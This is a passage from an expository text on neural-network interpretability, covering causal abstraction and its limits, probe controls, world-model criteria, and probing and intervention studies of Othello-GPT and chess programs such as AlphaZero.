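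### Causal abstraction

Researchers who want to know which algorithm a trained network runs have a similar problem, since they too look for a map from the states of a system to the states of an abstract machine. Many use a standard called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's states so that matching interventions on the two give equivalent results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls such a translation causally consistent.

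The algorithm consists of nodes, each of which computes a value from earlier nodes. In the simplest version, each node corresponds to its own group of neurons. But networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of numbers called latent variables. Each node then corresponds to its own group of latent variables.

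The test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and apply the alignment map to its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Do the same for a second input, called the base.
3. Overwrite the base's latent variables for one node with those of the source.
4. Reverse the alignment map and let the network finish its computation.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

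Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it as a graded measure of abstraction.

One task researchers use for this test is identifying the indirect object of a sentence. If a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one inner node, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Suppose that in the source sentence, the giver was named first. After the swap, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and outputs "Kristi". The network passes the test on this pair if it also switches to "Kristi". Only the two names count as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

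Interchange interventions meet part of Chalmers's demand, because they test states that no ordinary run of the network would produce.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test excludes almost nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five conditions:

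- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. This is input-injectivity, and it means that no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the activations makes that output the clear winner. This is output-surjectivity.
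- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each node of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The swaps must also use values that actual inputs can produce, possibly after other swaps. Researchers normally test only such swaps anyway.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is input-injective with probability 1 when its parameters are random and its arithmetic is exact. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but in practice these models seem able to produce every word.

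A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two neurons and there are only two inputs, p and q. Let the alignment map send the activations for p to (1, 1) and those for q to (2, 2). We can then tell from either coordinate alone which input the network received, and therefore what value every node of the algorithm should have. We can assign the algorithm's node to the first coordinate and leave the second free.

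If we swap q's node value into the run on p, we get (2, 1). Neither input produces this pair, so we can still decide which activations it stands for. We can tell from the pair that p was the base and q the source, so we can look up what the algorithm outputs after this swap and choose activations that make the network give the same output. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist.

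The full proof repeats this layer by layer. Any countable set of activations can be given distinct positions on the number line, so each latent variable can again identify the whole state. Every required output has uncountably many suitable activations, so some are always unused. Finally, the proof extends the map to all other activations while keeping it reversible.

The alignment map therefore already contains the correct answer to every swap. The network only has to keep a record of the input and be able to produce each output. Putnam's definition of "A" as a list of moments worked in much the same way. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would block the construction if the parts had to be neurons, but here the parts are latent variables defined by the map.

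### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, so they also trained alignment maps and tested them on swaps that had not appeared in training.

The experiments on the indirect-object task used Pythia, a family of language models, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learned the task. The researchers trained non-linear alignment maps, which were small reversible neural networks, on a million swaps. The maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes, whose parameters were random. A model with random parameters cannot identify indirect objects, so it cannot be running the algorithm that the test is meant to detect.

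This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A plausible explanation is that a random transformer still passes on the information in the sentence, so a powerful enough map can extract the pattern of names and do the remaining computation itself.

But the result depends on the test sentences, though new, using names that had also occurred in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier map had learned something tied to particular names. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% on the new names, and a linear one did reasonably well.

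A smaller experiment showed a similar problem. A network was given two pairs of short vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, and no if they were equal in only one. Even when the network's parameters were random, the most powerful alignment maps scored over 80% in matching it to an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

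The maps did not always work as well in practice as the theorem guarantees. For an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, no type of map scored much above 50% on the trained network. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

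### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to restrict the alignment map. A linear map, in which each latent variable is a weighted sum of activations, cannot store a separate answer for every swap. The usual justification for requiring linearity is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in flat subspaces of their activations. A practical reason to expect this is that layers typically begin by computing weighted sums, so later layers can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract.

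In the indirect-object experiments, the linear restriction worked well. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The most powerful non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout, even before the model had learned anything.

Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether

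(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

is true. One algorithm computes the two brackets and combines them with "or". Another uses the equivalent formula "x₃ = x₄ and (x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆)", so its intermediate values are different. The researchers trained one network specifically to use the two brackets and another to use the shorter formula. At the layer where they had put the intermediate values, linear maps gave a perfect score to the right algorithm in both networks, and about 75% and 65% to the wrong one. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

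This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish between algorithms when the encoding is linear. But the researchers had trained these networks to keep each intermediate value in its own set of neurons, which guaranteed a linear encoding. An ordinary network might encode these values differently. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers on a helix. These findings do not rule out every version of the linear hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out. Sutter and colleagues also cite studies that found recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way.

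Requiring the probe to be linear also rules out too little when there are no more items than dimensions. Suppose that a network represents each of the five cities by five numbers, and that none of the five vectors is a weighted sum of the others. If H is the matrix whose rows are these vectors and y is any list of five target values, the weights w = H⁻¹y reproduce y exactly. A linear probe can therefore fit the cities' longitudes perfectly, but it can fit them just as well if they are assigned to the cities in any of the other 119 orders. The same is true of 1,000 cities in a layer with 1,024 neurons, unless one city's vector happens to be a weighted sum of the others. A perfect score is informative only if the probe also works for cities that weren't used to choose the weights.

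### Controls for the power of a probe

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on a real property, such as part of speech, minus its accuracy on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that larger probes did about as well as linear ones on parts of speech but were much better at memorising random labels, and so were less selective.

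A random-network baseline keeps the real property and replaces the trained network with one whose parameters are random. The logic is that if the probe does equally well on both, the result is no evidence that training produced the structure. This control catches the 100% score in the indirect-object experiment, because the random and trained models did equally well on familiar names. It also shows why the test with new names is more informative, since the two models then came apart. (Researchers who study language models use simple word vectors as a baseline for a similar purpose.)

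Neither control shows which algorithm a network uses. The network that Sutter and colleagues trained on the two-bracket formula would differ from a random one in many ways, yet they found both algorithms in it using a non-linear map. There is also no agreed threshold of selectivity above which a result counts. Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity was never settled, and that it now applies to causal abstraction too.

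### Probes that do not depend on coordinates

Two networks can give identical outputs and still use different coordinates for their activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tries to derive the right type of probe from the principle that if a property belongs to the representation itself, a suitable family of probes should be able to detect it in both networks.

Lee and Kondor apply this to the last layer before the output, where the network multiplies its activations by a matrix to get a score for each possible word. They prove that if two networks always give the same scores, and neither has redundant dimensions, their last-layer activations are related by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). A family of probes should therefore stay the same under affine maps. Probes that each read a single neuron fail this requirement, because a change of coordinates may spread the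 same information over many neurons.

They also require the probes to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which keeps them simple. The only families that satisfy both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations.

This gives linear probes a better justification than habit, but only a partial one:

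- The proof about affine maps covers the last layer. In a middle layer, two networks with identical outputs could differ by a curved change of coordinates that later layers undo. Sutter and colleagues made their swaps for the indirect-object task in a middle layer.
- The second requirement does much of the work. Small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width also stay the same as a family under affine maps, since the change can be absorbed into their first set of weights. They drop out only because the sum of two such networks may need a wider one.
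- The principle does not tell us which degree to choose. With 1,024 activations, a single polynomial probe has 1,025 coefficients at degree 1, 525,825 at degree 2 and about 180 million at degree 3.

A probe's degree matters in practice. Lee and Kondor found that a restricted type of degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points (where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100) on a task that depended on agreement between words or word pieces in a text. Anyone who used only linear probes would have underestimated what the Pythia models encode.

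### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may fit, even with very simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations and check each one.

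There are many ways to compute this function. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas up to a modest length.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the whole job on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "true" and "false". Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

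They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and searching the network for places where interchange interventions gave a perfect score. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they disagree about which intermediate values the network computes or where it computes them.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

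These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for richer tasks. "Exclusive or" has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so an explanation has few facts to fit. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

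Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. For someone who only wants to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but give the same predictions. But according to the argument from training, a network succeeds because of a particular structure inside it. If several incompatible structures explain the network's behaviour equally well, its success is not evidence for one of them over the others.

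### Conditions for a world model

Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg try to exclude trivial cases by definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is a living room, a camera turns it into an image α(w), and the first part of the network turns the image into activations f₁(α(w)). The network contains a world model if a function g reads from these activations the same floor plan, showing where the robot is, that a function m would produce directly from the room:

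m(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the room.

If g could be any function, this would be trivial, because one could choose any g and define m as its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both g and m to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies in advance. The class for g might be the linear functions, and the class for m might be anything a person can readily describe, such as a human-given label. This requirement is a practical version of Lewis's restriction to natural relations, and it excludes the alignment maps that succeeded on random networks. It is also vague, as they admit, because no one has a complete list of the functions that people can readily describe.

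They add three conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it from the input. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output, since a network trained to report the robot's position would have to represent it. It is *causal* if it affects the output.

Their main example of a causal model is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed the neuron's value at one, and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron therefore influences the tone of the output but does not determine each character.

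The condition that a model be learned is stricter than it looks. Suppose a network receives a series of readings from a swinging pendulum. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and speed, but each reading contains only one of them. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that for a smooth system with n numbers in its state, 2n + 1 successive readings are generally enough to reconstruct a copy of the whole set of states, up to smooth stretching and bending. For the pendulum, that means five readings. If a researcher finds such a copy inside the network, it may already have been present in the input.

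That would be a reason not to credit the network with a discovery, but it would not weaken the claim about the pendulum. If anything, it would strengthen that claim, because anyone could recover the structure from the readings without the network.

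## The Othello board in a network trained on move lists

Board games suit these conditions well because a researcher can calculate the board state after every move, while a network trained only on lists of moves is never given it. The best-studied example is a small language model trained on Othello games.

### The game and the network

Othello is played by two players, black and white, on a board with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. Each new disc must enclose an unbroken straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. All the enclosed discs change colour. Black can therefore open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. If black chooses C5, the black discs on C5 and E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which turns black. White then has only E4 left and can reply on C4, C6 or E6.

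A record of the game lists only the squares played, such as "C5, C6, D6". To find the legal moves, one has to work out the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. It has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours or that discs have colours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

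On new games, the top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5. On test games absent from its training, it chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. They point out that some of the boards may still have been familiar, because different move lists, such as "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5", can lead to the same board.

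### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer, in per cent:

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The more powerful probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it could not work out the colours from the raw moves by itself. Training must have made them much easier to extract. But the linear probe failed on the trained network too, which left some doubt about how much of the computation the more powerful probe was still doing.

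Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They labeled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white in the same network.

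A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square. Let s be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = s·m

If a weighted sum of the activations gives m, the same sum gives the colour on black's turns, but on white's turns every weight needs the opposite sign. A linear probe uses the same weights on both players' turns. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m with s to recover the colour.

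The score of 75% fits this explanation. About 47% of the squares are empty on average over a 60-move game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the discs at random would therefore get about 73% of the squares right.

Nanda and colleagues remark that, in hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are sensible labels because the rules of Othello treat both players alike. With these labels, one rule for legal moves covers both players' turns. The researchers take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Someone who used only linear probes, for the good reasons discussed earlier, but labelled the discs black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network barely encodes their colours.

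The result also helps to meet the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set for a world model. The board is not a linear function of the list of moves, because discs change colour, although the list does show which squares are occupied. The correct output does not determine the board either. For example, the openings C5 and D6 leave different boards, but white's legal replies after either are C4, C6 and E6.

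### Changing a disc

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered it in 1,000 partial games. In each game, they chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They had to do this in several successive layers, because later layers also draw on unaltered activations from earlier moves. In one of their examples, the original disc reappeared in the next layer.

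If the altered board had N legal moves, the researchers compared them with the N moves the network rated most likely. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. Against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. Since each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one and so counts twice, 0.12 errors is about one wrong move for every 17 boards.

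They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have contained these boards, so the network cannot have memorised the answers.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one fixed vector per square to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. This is stronger evidence than the first intervention, which adjusted hundreds of activations step by step until a probe produced the desired output. That kind of adjustment may exploit some quirk of the network, which is much less likely with a single direction chosen in advance.

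These interventions show that the network's predictions depend on something that corresponds closely to the board, but not that every prediction depends on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Interventions still worked in these later positions, cutting the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network seems to combine the board with quicker methods.

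The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game, possibly because fewer discs matter by then. If a corner is the last empty square, only the 21 discs on its row, column and diagonal can affect whether a move there is legal, so a network gains nothing in training by keeping track of the colours of the other 42.

### Other networks and individual neurons

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the result extends beyond one small network. They trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters, on the same kinds of move lists. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Previous training on ordinary text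 helped little and often made performance worse.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that aligned one model's activations with another's, instead of training probes. In one version of the test, the procedure had no information about which activations came from the same position. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", by which they mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without paired examples.

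Their detailed scores support a weaker conclusion, because they measure how similar two models' activations are after alignment, not how well either model matches the true board. The scores range from 72.6% to 97.2% when the procedure received no matched pairs. The aligned models had each learned from only 20,000 games, and the versions trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. Two models can therefore have very similar activations before either reliably produces legal moves. The models' success at producing legal moves extends the original finding to larger networks, but the alignment scores add little evidence that those networks encode an accurate board.

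Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how the network gets from the board to a predicted move. For each neuron in the original network, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it turned over. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

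One such pattern might be an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded to a pattern of this type and recorded how often the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. This happened in 28.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 9.4% of positions where a different pattern did. These neurons are clearly involved in the rules that the trees describe. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

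When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its accuracy dropped sharply. The trees therefore probably describe activity that affects the network's predictions.

### A bag of heuristics

The same neurons also support a less impressive description of what the network learned. A 2024 post by Lin and colleagues, two of whom later worked on the decision trees, is titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Singh and colleagues quote one of the rules it reports. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.

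This rule of thumb covers only part of one column and ignores the colours the discs had before the move. If the move to A4 captured discs only along row A, the neuron may give the wrong owner for the discs in column 4, and other neurons have to correct it. A programmer would instead write one procedure that searches outwards from any square in all eight directions.

The network's design makes such local rules plausible. A person keeps track of the game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It therefore has to compute the current board from the whole list in a few steps.

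The probes and interventions provide good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, but they don't show whether it has a compact general version of the rule for turning discs over. The heuristics reading is compatible with them because it concerns the rules in the network's world model, not the states. The neurons found so far suggest that much of the network's calculation is piecemeal. That description is also incomplete, because Maar (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues, found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not fit simple rules about individual squares.

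Such mixtures may be common. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that sophisticated mechanisms in language models exist alongside cruder ones. They therefore ask which mechanism performs a given task, and count something as a representation only if its causal role explains the model's success. The board in Othello-GPT meets this requirement for predicting moves.

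In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree, from none in a system that only memorises examples to a lot in one that captures the target's regularities compactly and predicts well under many conditions. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that most current networks fall in between. They capture real regularities, but in fragments that work locally and in variables that do not match the natural ones for the subject. A network with an accurate board and a patchwork of rules for updating it would fit that description. In practice, such a patchwork can fail on a task for which no fragment was ever useful.

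### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks on new tasks of this kind. Any method of learning has to go beyond the examples it is given, and its inductive bias is its tendency to do so in some ways and not others. If a network has acquired the Othello board as a world model, they argue, it should generalise from a few examples in a way that depends on the board. Their test works as follows:

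1. Assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each board. All lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same label, so "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" always share one.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists. This means continuing its training briefly so that it predicts the labels instead of the next move.
3. Use the copy to predict labels for lists held back from this training.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
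5. Compare the copies' predictions for pairs of lists.

There is no correct label for a board that did not occur among the examples. The test therefore looks only at whether predictions agree. Let φ(x) be the board that results from the list x, and let m(x) be the label that a fine-tuned copy predicts for it. Averaged over all the copies, the two scores are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

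D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network gives equal boards equal labels, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different boards. Because two independent random labels agree half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, since one that always output 0 would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, while one that output random labels would score 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB.

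The test also had to rule out an easy way of passing. In random games, two lists usually lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order. A network could then score highly by noting which squares were occupied and ignoring the colours. The researchers therefore used 210 openings of ten moves that were all reorderings of one another, so that a network had to take the order of play into account.

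They applied the test to a transformer and to four types of network that process a list one item at a time. The "pre-trained" networks had first learned to predict Othello moves, and the "untrained" ones started fine-tuning with random parameters.

| | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pre-trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
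| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves did not make the transformer more likely to give identical boards the same label (R-IB), and it made the transformer noticeably worse at telling different boards apart (D-IB). The other four networks improved on R-IB and got worse on D-IB. Some of the untrained networks' high D-IB scores mean little. For example, the untrained RNN scored 0.990 on D-IB but only 0.228 on R-IB, which is close to what random answers would produce. The untrained transformer's scores can't be dismissed this way, because both are fairly high.

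Vafa and colleagues suspected that the pre-trained networks group boards by their legal moves. The boards after C5 and after D6 would then be in the same group, because they allow the same replies. To check this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that share the same legal moves and for pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on the rest, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern.

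Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the complete board. The Mamba networks often placed discs wrongly, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true board. The researchers conclude that a network often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the next legal moves.

### What fine-tuning tests

Vafa and colleagues say that their method tests how a network learns, not what its fixed representations encode, so a network can have good representations and still score low. The low scores therefore don't show that the earlier probes were mistaken or that the networks have no board.

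Suppose that a network's activations contain a perfect board b and also a record h of the order of the moves, and that the fine-tuned label depends on a weighted sum:

w·b + v·h

Fine-tuning chooses the weights w and v to fit 100 examples. Since v need not be zero, two lists that lead to the same board may get different labels, which lowers R-IB even though the board is encoded perfectly. D-IB can also drop if w·b adds up contributions from 64 separate squares, because two boards that differ in only one disc will then usually get the same label. For most purposes that is a sensible way to generalise, but here the experimenters drew a new random label for every board, regardless of how similar the boards were.

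The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The scores therefore measure the network and the fine-tuning procedure together.

The results were different when Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three tasks with less arbitrary labels. The pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time about whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The scores were 96.5% and 85.5% for whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and 99.6% and 96.7% for whether black held more of the edge squares. Pre-training helped all five types of network on all three tasks. Counting discs of each colour requires more than the set of legal moves, so this counts against the idea that the networks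 keep only that set.

Vafa and colleagues present the same tasks as support for their test. They report that networks with a better ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB also did better on the tasks, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 for accuracy, given without a sign. Recalculating the correlations from the ten pairs of scores in the table above gives almost exactly the same sizes, but they are all negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio did worse. The untrained RNN is an extreme case that strongly affects the result, but the correlations remain negative without it. These figures therefore do not support using the ratio to predict how well a network will handle new tasks that depend on the board.

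The test still answers a question that the earlier experiments did not ask. Interventions show that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves, which is the task it was trained on. Someone who wants to use a network for other purposes needs to know whether it will also draw on the board when it learns something new. For random labels, the transformer's scores give no sign that pre-training helped. For simple properties of the board, it clearly did. The claim that a model "uses" a structure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, just as a claim about the ring of months is incomplete until someone specifies the quantity. (Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to planetary orbits, where the network did poorly even on a natural quantity.)

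### What the experiments establish about the source

As in the mountain-car experiment, the claim about the world is true, but the researchers already knew it and the probes did not establish it. A program that applied the rules of Othello generated the games of random moves, and Li and colleagues used the same rules to calculate the labels for training their probes.

Someone who had the move lists but had never heard of Othello could not have trained those probes, because the lists do not include the colours of the discs. They might try to guess what to look for, but even researchers who knew the rules initially chose labels that a linear probe could not recover.

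That person could still test whether the network had learned regularities that extend beyond its training data. The experiment without C5 openings requires only enough of the lists to judge which moves occur. Its success shows that the network's predictions carry over to games it wasn't trained on, but doesn't identify the structure responsible. Two descriptions of the source that allow the same moves in every continuation would pass equally well, even if only one of them specified the colours of discs that could no longer affect the game.

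Freeborn's definition of understanding requires stable "bridge principles" that connect a network's internal model to its target. The experimenters supplied these connections for Othello by assigning one symbol to each square, and they could check every reconstructed board against the true one. A researcher making a claim about an unfamiliar source would have to establish such connections through measurements, and would have no known answer to check the result against.

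## Concepts in chess and Go programs

Programs trained to win at chess or Go receive the board as input, unlike Othello-GPT, which had to infer it from a list of moves. Finding the board inside them therefore doesn't show that they inferred it. Researchers instead ask whether these networks encode properties of the position that the input doesn't state directly, such as whether a king is safe, which pieces are under threat, or whether a group of Go stones can survive. They also ask whether what the networks encode is true of the game.

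The best-known such program is AlphaZero, which DeepMind gave the rules of chess but no human games. It learned by playing against itself. Its network receives 8 × 8 × 119 numbers, which record the current position, the seven before it, and details such as castling rights. The network computes a probability for each move and an expected result, and a tree search uses both to decide which continuations to explore.

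King safety is a function of the position, which a chess network receives as input. The network can put information about king safety in a form that later layers can easily use, but it cannot add any.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, measured how easily a simple probe could extract chess concepts from AlphaZero. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. Many of their rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written scores for king safety, threats and piece mobility. They wrote 116 more, for features such as pins and forks.

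For concepts with a range of values, they chose a linear probe's weights w and constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

where z is a layer's activations for a position, c is the concept's value there, and the first sum runs over N positions from human games. The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so the probe can draw on only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations.

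They compared the results with two baselines. One was a probe trained on the raw input instead of the activations, and the other was a probe trained to predict random numbers, much like Hewitt and Liang's random labels. They also probed the network at many points in training, so the earliest results show what a probe can decode from a nearly untrained network.

The raw-input baseline matters because a probe can compute some concepts, such as the number of pieces on each side, directly from the input. A perfect score on such a concept is no evidence of what the network has learned. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position is much harder to extract. The probe's R² for it was very low at first, began to rise after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the later layers from 64,000 steps on. Probe scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps,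 when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave similar results.

Scores for several concepts about pawns stayed near zero, perhaps because the penalty on weights makes it hard for the probes to read features spread over many squares. The score for threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, which suggests that the network uses threats as an intermediate step. But the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the network, so the network must account for at least one future move by the opponent.

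McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's expected result from the concepts. Early in training, the number and type of pieces mattered most, while king safety and mobility became important only later. They acknowledge that their approach measures only correlation, and explain why it is hard to test whether the network uses the concepts. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so changing one concept changes another.

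### What a chess network does with what it encodes

Later researchers did intervene on activations, mostly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that require looking ahead. Changing the activations at the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects on the network's output. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead, though this ability varies greatly with the position.

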